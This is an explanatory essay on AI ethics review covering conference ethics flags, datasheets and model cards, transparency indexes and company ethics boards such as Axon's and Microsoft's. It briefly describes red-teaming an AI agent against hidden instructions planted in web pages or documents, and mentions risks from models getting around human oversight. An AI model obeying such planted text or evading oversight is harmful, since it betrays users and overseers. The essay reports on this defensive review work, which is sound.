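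Prunkl and colleagues suggest that a late requirement may still affect the next project, because researchers who expect to answer questions about harm have a reason to think about them sooner. So far there is little sign of a large effect. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, classified the main research questions of about 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They found that 12% concerned society, and that attention to societal issues fluctuated without a clear trend. The study did not test conference rules, and a researcher can avoid harm without writing about society. But if the rules had quickly changed what most researchers chose to study, the results would probably show some trace of it.

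### The burden on reviewers

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it needed 20,518 reviewers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 rate, about 800 of the 2025 submissions would be flagged. With two ethics reviewers for each flagged paper and four or five papers for each reviewer, the conference would need about 360 ethics reviewers, fewer than the 396 it recruited in 2023.

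Ethics review of flagged papers is therefore manageable, but an expert check of every paper's statement would not be. Even reviewing the flagged papers takes longer than the organisers intended. Ethics reviewers in 2021 were not supposed to need the whole paper, but they had to read it to judge whether the authors had dealt with a problem.

Conferences could save much of this time by reducing mistaken flags. Requiring a written reason for each flag would help ethics reviewers find the problem and might discourage reviewers from flagging a paper only because they dislike it. An automatic search for withdrawn datasets at submission would find some of the clearest cases before anyone had to flag them, while authors still had time to respond.

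### Should reviewers judge a paper's subject?

Some researchers object that peer reviewers should judge whether a paper is correct and original, not whether they approve of its subject. Machine learning reviewers are chosen for their technical knowledge, and they may disagree about surveillance or military research for political reasons. A few reviewers who disapproved of a topic could then make it unpublishable. Prunkl and colleagues warn that impact requirements could polarise researchers along political lines.

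In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM had to decide whether to publish a paper on internet censorship. "Encore: Lightweight Measurement of Web Censorship with Cross-Origin Requests" had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test which websites were blocked, without their knowledge or consent. The research could help expose censorship, but visiting a banned site might have put some of those people at risk. Reviewers with no shared standard could reasonably have accepted or rejected the paper. After long debates, the programme committee published it with a statement at the top about its ethical problems.

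Defenders of ethics review reply that conferences already influence what people study by deciding which papers get attention. Hecht and colleagues add that reviewers who ask about harm are only holding claims of social benefit to the usual standard of evidence. This is a good argument for making authors discuss harms, but it does not justify rejecting a paper because reviewers expect the harms to outweigh the benefits, and Hecht and colleagues do not use it that way.

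Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 often hesitated to blame one paper for a problem that its whole field shared. For example, one argued that a paper on generating images should not lose its place over the risk of misuse, because every paper on the subject posed the same risk. That seems fair to the individual team, but if every team can point to the rest of the field, nobody has to act. Rejecting one paper at a time will not solve the problem either.

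Conferences would probably do best to treat conduct and subject matter differently. They can fairly reject a paper whose authors collected data without the necessary consent or refused to replace a withdrawn dataset, because reviewers can establish the facts and authors can know the rules in advance. For effects on society, reviewers could require a specific, well-supported discussion, and safeguards for any planned release that is dangerous, without ruling the topic out. Conferences already come close to doing this, but they seldom explain it. In 2022 people were still asking the NeurIPS ethics chairs whether an ethical problem alone could get a technically sound paper rejected.

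### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a flagged paper should confidentially disclose the type of concern and whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference would then assess the concern without passing the earlier reviews or scores to the technical reviewers.

Under this rule, authors could no longer drop a promise just because new reviewers had never heard of it. Confidentiality is important too, because telling every reviewer about a flag could punish authors twice. In 2021 Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues reported that inexperienced reviewers were biased against papers they knew another conference had rejected.

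However, the rule would also carry mistakes forward. If one reviewer wrongly flagged a researcher, the researcher would have to respond to that flag at every later conference. It would be better to carry forward only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed, along with any change the authors had promised. This would also give the next conference much less work.

The rule would depend on cooperation between conferences. ICLR's reviews are public, so another conference could check whether authors had disclosed a flag from there, but it could not easily do the same for papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML. Authors could also choose a conference without the rule or post the paper online. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) called for the community to coordinate and do more research on how well ethics review works. Conferences could do both by trying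 the rule on a random half of confirmed flags and comparing how many authors in each half changed their methods.

### Reviewing a project earlier

Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while researchers can still change their data and experiments. The dropout team, for example, might describe the school records and the planned tests before training the model. A reviewer could then ask for error rates by race while they would be easy to add.

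The requirement would be hard to apply to everyone because conferences would have to review plans for thousands of projects that researchers might never finish or might submit elsewhere. Teams in a competitive field would also worry about revealing their ideas months in advance. Barnett and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that authors submit their ethics statement when they register an abstract, about a week before the full paper is due. That might prevent some last-minute statements, but a week is far too short to collect better data.

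An early review could work for a narrower group, such as teams that plan to collect new data about people or publish a large dataset. Papers in the NeurIPS datasets track receive ethics flags at more than three times the rate of other papers. Once other researchers have downloaded a dataset, its creators can't reliably withdraw it. Researchers continued to use several withdrawn datasets in NeurIPS submissions. One team told its ethics reviewer in 2021 that it had picked such a dataset simply because an earlier conference paper had used it.

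## Datasheets and model cards

Researchers sometimes choose a dataset because an earlier paper used it, and know little else about it. A datasheet could tell them more. In it, the dataset's creators explain how they gathered the data, what it contains and what nobody should use it for. In a model card, developers describe a model's purpose, its test results for different groups of people and its limits. Both documents are for whoever uses the data or the model next, whereas impact assessment forms mainly help an organisation decide about its own project.

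### Both documents for one project

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow seven stages in a dataset's life. Creators should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer them as the work proceeds. This is a shortened datasheet for an imagined project on predicting school dropout:

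| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To study which students fail to graduate on time. The state education department paid for the work. |
| Composition | 40,000 students from 60 public high schools, with test scores, attendance, disciplinary records, family income and race. Attendance is missing for 6%, mostly students who changed schools. |
| Collection | Schools recorded the data for their own administration from 2014 to 2022. Nobody asked students or parents for consent to research. |
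| Preprocessing | The team deleted names and replaced missing attendance with the school's average. |
| Uses | Research on dropout. Not for decisions about discipline or admission. |
| Distribution | Only to researchers who sign an agreement with the state. |
| Maintenance | The team corrects errors once a year and lists the changes. |

The preprocessing entry could help another researcher avoid a mistake they would probably never notice if they had only the cleaned file. Filling the gaps with averages makes students who changed schools appear to have ordinary attendance, so a model may fail to flag some who are in trouble.

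Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document of one or two pages with nine sections. They wanted developers to report results by group because an average can hide serious failures. Gebru and colleagues cite a test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. The systems were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. A card for the dropout model, again with invented figures, might contain the following:

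| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Decision-tree model, version 1.2, March 2026, with an address for questions |
| Intended use | Helping counsellors decide whom to offer tutoring; not for assigning students to classes or disciplining them |
| Factors | Race, sex, family income and size of school |
| Metrics | Wrong flags: the share of flagged students who graduate on time. False alarm rate: the share of students graduating on time whom the model flags |
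| Evaluation data | 1,000 students who started at the same schools in 2021 |
| Training data | The 40,000 students in the datasheet |
| Quantitative analyses | Wrong flags: 73%. False alarm rate: 12% for white students, 45% for Black students, 33% for others. Too few students to report race and sex together |
| Ethical considerations | A flag may lower a teacher's expectations, so only counsellors see the scores |
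| Caveats and recommendations | Nobody has tested the model in another state; retest it every year |

A school that saw only the overall false alarm rate, which is 19% here, would not know that the model wrongly flags nearly half of the Black students who go on to graduate.

AI companies often publish a longer document, a system card, which covers the whole product as well as the model. For the dropout project, it would also describe the screen where counsellors see the scores, the controls on who can log in, and what happened when testers tried to misuse the system. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, described outside experts' attempts to get dangerous advice from the model and compared an early version's answers with the released version's. Some later system cards run to more than a hundred pages.

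### What authors fill in and what they skip

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, displays a model card on a model's page if the author has supplied one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card in October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share at 67% of nearly two million models by August 2025. The median card had 238 words, about half a page, which is shorter than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

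Liang and colleagues searched the 2022 cards for keywords that marked each section:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

In model cards, developers mostly explained how they had trained a model and rarely described what it did badly. But models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

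Later figures are hard to compare because researchers count differently. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to audit 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. On average, the models had 19.5% of the model-card information the software looked for, and none had more than half. About 73% declared a licence, but only 39% declared a dataset. The audit counted only machine-readable fields, so a developer who described a model's limits in prose might get no credit.

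*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found more complete documentation. In a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% covered evaluation metrics and roughly 60% covered uses the model was not meant for. Developers cannot have improved their reporting of evaluation that much in three years, and most of the difference probably comes from which cards were sampled and a more generous way of counting. Even in this sample, only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's decisions.

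Dataset cards, Hugging Face's version of datasheets, had similar gaps. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets had a non-empty card in July 2022. In its samples of 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards, ethical considerations were the subject covered least often.

By January 2024, 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded (*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, 2024). Good documentation may attract users, or creators may document their data more carefully once people start using it.

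### Do authors reflect while writing?

Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate datasheets, because they hoped that answering the questions would make creators reconsider what they were doing. Developers have often automated documentation anyway. In 2022, tools that inserted standard text produced about 85% of the few environmental sections in Hugging Face model cards.

Software can now write an entire model card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models from their papers and files. It made no factual errors in 26 of the cards (54%), and the rest typically had one faulty section each. The generated text differed most from the developers' own in sections that required judgement, such as caveats. All 48 models were popular and already had long cards. The language model relied heavily on the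 papers, so it would have much less to work with for a neglected model without one.

Newer language models would probably make fewer errors, and an accurate automatic card is more useful to readers than no card. However, a developer who generates a card automatically doesn't have to ask whom a false alarm might hurt. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) instead presents a tool that nudges developers to complete the sections themselves. Software could also fill in just the dates, file sizes and licence, and leave the intended uses and risks to the author.

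### Do users choose better?

Datasheets can help engineers spot ethical problems in training data, according to a study cited in *Right the docs* (2023), but an engineer who spots a problem may still use the data.

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding model cards increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, taking 40 minutes per card on average. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in that batch, but such different results leave the size of any effect very uncertain.

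Downloads are also a poor measure of whether people choose well. A school official outside the state who read the dropout card should probably not download the model, but that decision would count as a failure in this experiment. A better test would give people a task and several models, only some of them suitable, and compare how often people with and without cards chose a suitable one.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer model cards with more code examples. However, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) manually checked 500 models and found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

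### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Studies of Hugging Face miss many of the most widely used models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their main models for download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what 13 companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

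Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89% of cases. The companies could then dispute the scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
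| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score in 2025 overstates how much companies reduced their disclosure. The 2025 index introduced 55 new indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. It also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

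The companies most readily disclosed information that helps sell their models. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

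### Missing training data

Companies scored worst on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. The average score was 15%, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. Model cards have always allowed such omissions. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary methods.

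Wan and colleagues point to lawsuits as one reason companies don't disclose their training data. A company that lists the books it used may give the writers evidence to sue, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Companies may also want to keep a good source of data from competitors. Disclosure is still possible despite these pressures, since IBM earned every point on data and computing power. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may worry about inheriting legal trouble from a model they build into their own products.

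Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open model releases it examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The EU AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. The summary will give readers much less information than a datasheet, but companies that want to sell in Europe can no longer leave their training data entirely undocumented.

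### Auditing an incomplete record

Nobody has to verify a datasheet or a model card before its author publishes it. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. A card that is accurate when the developer writes it can be wrong a year later, for example if schools start recording attendance differently or the developer changes the threshold for a red label. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index did not disclose how they number and retire versions of their models, so their customers may not know which version a document describes.

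Defenders of documentation can reply that even an incomplete record gives an auditor somewhere to start. If the dropout card reports a false alarm rate of 12% for white students, a journalist with the school records can check it. Nine of the 13 companies list the risks they considered, and outsiders can test a model for those risks and look for others missing from the list. Outsiders can sometimes write the record themselves. Years after the release of BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models, researchers produced a datasheet for it and found duplicates and copyright problems.

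Outside scrutiny can also get companies to disclose more. During the 2024 edition of the index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. By 2025, eight of the 13 had described how they protect their model weights from theft. Most signatories of the White House commitments had published nothing on this subject by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of this change to the index. But auditors can use only what companies make public, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share information privately.

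A partial record can mislead if the author chooses which part to publish. The dropout team could truthfully report that its model ranks students well and leave out the false alarms. Sites such as Hugging Face could make this harder by requiring authors to mark each empty section "not tested", "not applicable" or "not disclosed". A school considering the model would then know whether the team had withheld the error rates by race or had never measured them.

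## Ethics boards and review teams in companies

Outsiders who read a model card learn only what the company decided to publish. A company's own reviewers can look at a product while engineers are still designing it, question the people building it, and sometimes stop it. But these reviewers depend on the company for information and usually for their jobs or fees, and in most cases the company can ignore their advice.

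These bodies fall into four groups according to their power:

| Form and example | Who appoints it | What it reviews | Does its view bind the company? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory council: Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | The company at first, later with members' help | Products in development, under confidentiality agreements | No | Its own reports |
| Internal review committee: Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Management | Research, projects and partnerships | Management decides | Little about individual cases |
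| Central office: Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Management | Projects that meet set criteria | Staff must follow its rules, but executives can change them | A yearly report with totals and selected cases |
| Body with legal authority: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | The company's direction, not single projects | It elects most of the directors | Little |

### Google's external council

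On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on hard questions under its AI principles, such as face recognition. Google chose all the members, who included a philosopher, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. In the announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, promised four meetings that year and a public report.

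The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, also a council member, described the plan for the first meeting in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019). The council would spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in a face recognition policy that Google's staff had drafted. Google told her it had looked for people who would speak frankly but change their minds when they learned something new.

The council never met. Within a week the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had withdrawn, saying it was not the right forum, and Google employees had petitioned for James's removal over her views on immigration and LGBTQ rights, according to Mobile World Live. Other critics objected to the drone company's links with the US military. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment", Time reported.

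The employees' concern was reasonable, because AI systems can treat immigrants and transgender people badly, and a member's opinion of those groups could affect the council's advice. But a council acceptable to everyone at Google would have been a poor sample of the public. Google could have published its criteria and invited nominations before choosing members. Instead it announced a finished list, so people who disliked the selection could only attack the individuals on it.

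### What Axon's board achieved

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the main American supplier of police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board lasted four years and changed several products, so it is a better example of what an advisory group can do.

Axon picked the first members of its AI ethics board, who then suggested others. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people with a background in law enforcement. Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Members could receive $15,000 a year for two full meetings. They sent detailed questions to engineers and product managers, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended meetings.

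Members of Axon's ethics board had to keep quiet about a product during development but could discuss it once the company made it public. If Axon abandoned the product, they had to stay silent. This was a sensible compromise, but it meant the public might never hear about the board's most successful advice.

In its best-known recommendation, the board concluded in 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and that it should first at least work equally well across races and genders. Axon agreed not to develop face-matching products "given the current state of the technology", according to *Axon AI Ethics Board*, a short history by the Policing Project, the group at New York University's law school that staffed the board. Public opposition to face recognition was growing, so the board may not deserve all the credit, but Axon made this commitment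 a year before Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on selling the technology to police.

Axon also adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a system that reads licence plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The company withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and trained employees to recognise their own biases. Most of these accounts come from the board or its staff, but outsiders could check the main decisions against the products Axon sold.

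### The Taser drone

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. The company proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Because members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, they also specified the controls Axon would need if it did.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan for Axon to place Taser drones and surveillance cameras in schools and other public places. The board had never evaluated this use, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, later said he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

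Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined knowing they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that Axon had bypassed them on its Taser drone plan, which involved the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Axon paused the project the same day, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

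Axon had a serious argument that police could sometimes use the drone instead of lethal force. It later estimated that this was possible in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed, but it did not share the analysis with reporters. The former board members feared that officers who see people only as figures on a screen would use force more readily. A careful trial might have helped settle the question, but Smith's plan for schools went far beyond the trial that the board had already rejected.

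The resignations therefore stopped the project, at least for a time, which the vote had not done. But members can resign only once, and the company can then choose their successors. In September 2022 Axon announced a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice-president, that advises on a limited number of products a year. A year later, The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found no public reports or published operating principles from the council. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Axon had not supplied a Taser drone to anyone, but it was still exploring the idea and had bought a company that makes drones for military and police use.

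In December 2025 Axon also returned to face recognition. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that check faces against two watch lists with about 7,000 people in total, according to the Associated Press. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and the police analysed possible matches later at the station. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy, especially for darker-skinned people.

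Axon had tied its 2019 commitment to the state of the technology, so better technology could justify a trial. But the board had also called for proof of benefits and open public debate before any police force adopted face recognition. Friedman said Axon should publish its evaluations, and that neither police forces nor their suppliers should make this decision alone. The province's privacy commissioner received the police's impact assessment only on the day they announced the trial.

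### How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use

An outside board that meets twice a year cannot examine every product of a large company. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which has permanent staff, has reviewed "sensitive uses" of AI since 2019. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains that a project qualifies if someone could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that:

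- has a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities;
- causes significant physical or psychological injury; or
- restricts or undermines human rights.

Because misuse counts, a team cannot avoid review by describing only what it intends. One product that went through the process was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account:

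1. The product qualified for review because it can take actions for the user.
2. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, to identify the main risks. One was that a web page or document could contain hidden instructions that the agent would follow.
3. The product team tested whether the agent resisted such attacks, avoided harmful content and kept to its task.
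4. The team added safeguards. The agent asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.
5. Microsoft released the agent through an early-access programme in March 2026, collected feedback, and made it generally available in June.

The limit on evaluating employees addresses societal impact because it protects people who may not have chosen to use the product. A review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, also directly affected people's safety. The reviewers and the product team worried that users would leave out important details. For example, someone with a sore calf might not mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it.

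Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses of AI between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly three times as many as Stanford's faculty panel reviewed in its first five years. These made up almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 cases Microsoft has handled since 2019. Over 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and the life sciences. A separate process covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. In that process, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then determines which requirements apply.

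These figures show that a company can review AI on a scale no university panel has attempted, but not how strict the reviews are. Microsoft's account omits how many projects the company refused or substantially changed. Microsoft also chose which cases to describe, and it gives no test results to support its statement that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks.

Microsoft said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that Microsoft had turned down a Californian police force that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The office also keeps a list of "restricted uses", which are subject to specific limits, according to a filing in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.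 Microsoft could publish the number of refusals without revealing any customer's plans, and the number matters because five refusals in 450 cases would mean something very different from 100.

A council led by Smith and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the office's work. Its other members are executives from across the company, including sales. They can enforce a decision, which few outside advisers can do, but they are also responsible for Microsoft's commercial success, and refusing a customer's project means losing the sale. A committee of the board of directors receives regular updates, but it is too far from daily work to check many cases.

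### A disputed paper at Google

Companies also review the research their employees want to publish. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work that introduced datasheets and model cards, jointly ran Google's Ethical AI team. With several colleagues and outside academics, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and their tendency to repeat biases in their training data. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

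Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper had been submitted for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored research on reducing the harms it described. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not tell her. In December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

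Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential documents out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper appeared at an academic conference the following month.

A company has good reasons to check research for errors and trade secrets, and Dean's criticisms might have been fair comments in an ordinary peer review. But unlike an author rejected by a journal, an employee whose company refuses permission cannot submit the paper elsewhere. Google was also judging criticism of technology it sold. Reuters reported that December that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked for a positive tone in at least one of them. If reviewers can ask for that, readers cannot tell whether a company's published research reflects what its researchers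 found.

Google promised to change its procedures after the dispute. It could have made the review process fairer by giving authors written reasons, setting a deadline, and letting them appeal to someone who did not manage the product they criticised.

A company's internal review can block a paper that might embarrass the company, but it can also approve research that harms other people. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists cases in which companies approved research that later drew strong criticism, including a Microsoft chatbot that could spread disinformation and a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of Uighurs in China.

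### Closed teams and new stages of review

Permanent staff have more time than outside advisers, but a company can dissolve their team without explaining the decision to anyone. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. Microsoft cut the last members of its Ethics and Society team in 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and then a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI. Miles Brundage, who led the second team and left OpenAI when the team closed, had been one of the nine members who resigned from Axon's ethics board.

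Companies often say they are moving ethics specialists closer to product teams. This can be an improvement, since a specialist who works with engineers every day may hear about a problem sooner. But the specialist then usually has fewer colleagues to support an objection and reports to a manager who wants to launch the product.

Other companies have kept a central committee. In 2022 Google DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee, which played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By 2025 it had two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by senior executives, checked research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Google had by then removed its list of banned applications from those principles, so reviewers had fewer firm rules to apply. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder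 Shane Legg, recommended safety measures for very advanced AI.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership could accept or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the leadership's decisions. OpenAI had said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns.

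OpenAI began to rewrite its rules in August 2026 after concluding that the framework it wrote largely in 2023 was obsolete for systems that could hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company added two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

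Review before staff use matters because an AI agent inside a company may have access to valuable code and computer systems long before a customer sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The new review requirement seems to go further. But a review by colleagues can still become a formality if the company is in a hurry, and outsiders need to know who can reject a model and how often they do.

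### Bodies with legal authority

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether Facebook and Instagram should remove or restore particular posts, and Meta has agreed to treat those decisions as binding. The board has no such power over Meta's general policies. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them.

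A company's board of directors has much broader authority than an ethics board. In November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him but lacked the support of the employees the company needed to operate.

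Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, Fortune reported in October 2026 from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. The stock restriction should make trustees less likely than shareholders to favour profit over safety. However, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it under certain conditions.

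The trust does not review individual research projects, so a researcher with an ethical objection would have to rely on managers or directors to act. It influences the company mainly through directors who know that it can replace them. A trust could use this power well and leave little public evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell an effective trust from a passive one.

### Five design choices

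Companies can learn from these cases before they set up a board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identify five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. Three outside boards made these choices in different ways:

| Choice | Google's council | Axon's first board | Meta's Oversight Board |
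|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on hard questions under Google's principles | Advise on AI products for police | Decide whether posts stay up |
| Legal structure | Panel set up by Google | Panel set up by Axon | Separate company under a trust that Meta funds |
| Members | 8, all chosen by Google | 11, later 12; members helped choose new ones | 22 in 2023; members select new ones |
| Decisions | Advice | Advice, including votes and public reports | Binding on individual posts |
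| Resources | Four meetings planned | Two full meetings a year, with outside staff | $20 million a year |

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee could choose an ethics board's first members, as one did at Meta. That would have helped Google most, since its council collapsed over appointments. Membership was less of a problem at Axon, where board members worked together productively for years despite strong disagreements.

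At Axon, the weakness was in how decisions were made. Under its operating principles, the company was supposed to consult the board, but nothing happened automatically if it did not. A contract with a separate legal body could have made consultation an enforceable duty. Even then, Schuett and colleagues point out, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is normally liability for breach of contract. A company might accept that liability to sell a profitable product.

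They therefore also discuss pressure that does not depend on a contract, such as publishing the board's advice or resigning. Axon's board did both, but it might have had more influence if Axon had had to publish the board's opinion with any announcement of a new weapon. Smith could still have proposed drones for schools, but schools and investors would have known from the start that nobody on the board had evaluated the idea.

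Funding affects a review body's independence as well as how many cases it can examine. Meta pays for the Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, so it cannot easily punish the board for an unwelcome decision by cutting its next budget. Members of Axon's ethics board received only modest fees, which probably made it easier for them to resign. Full-time reviewers can examine more cases, but they have more reason to avoid a serious conflict with the company because they could lose their salaries.

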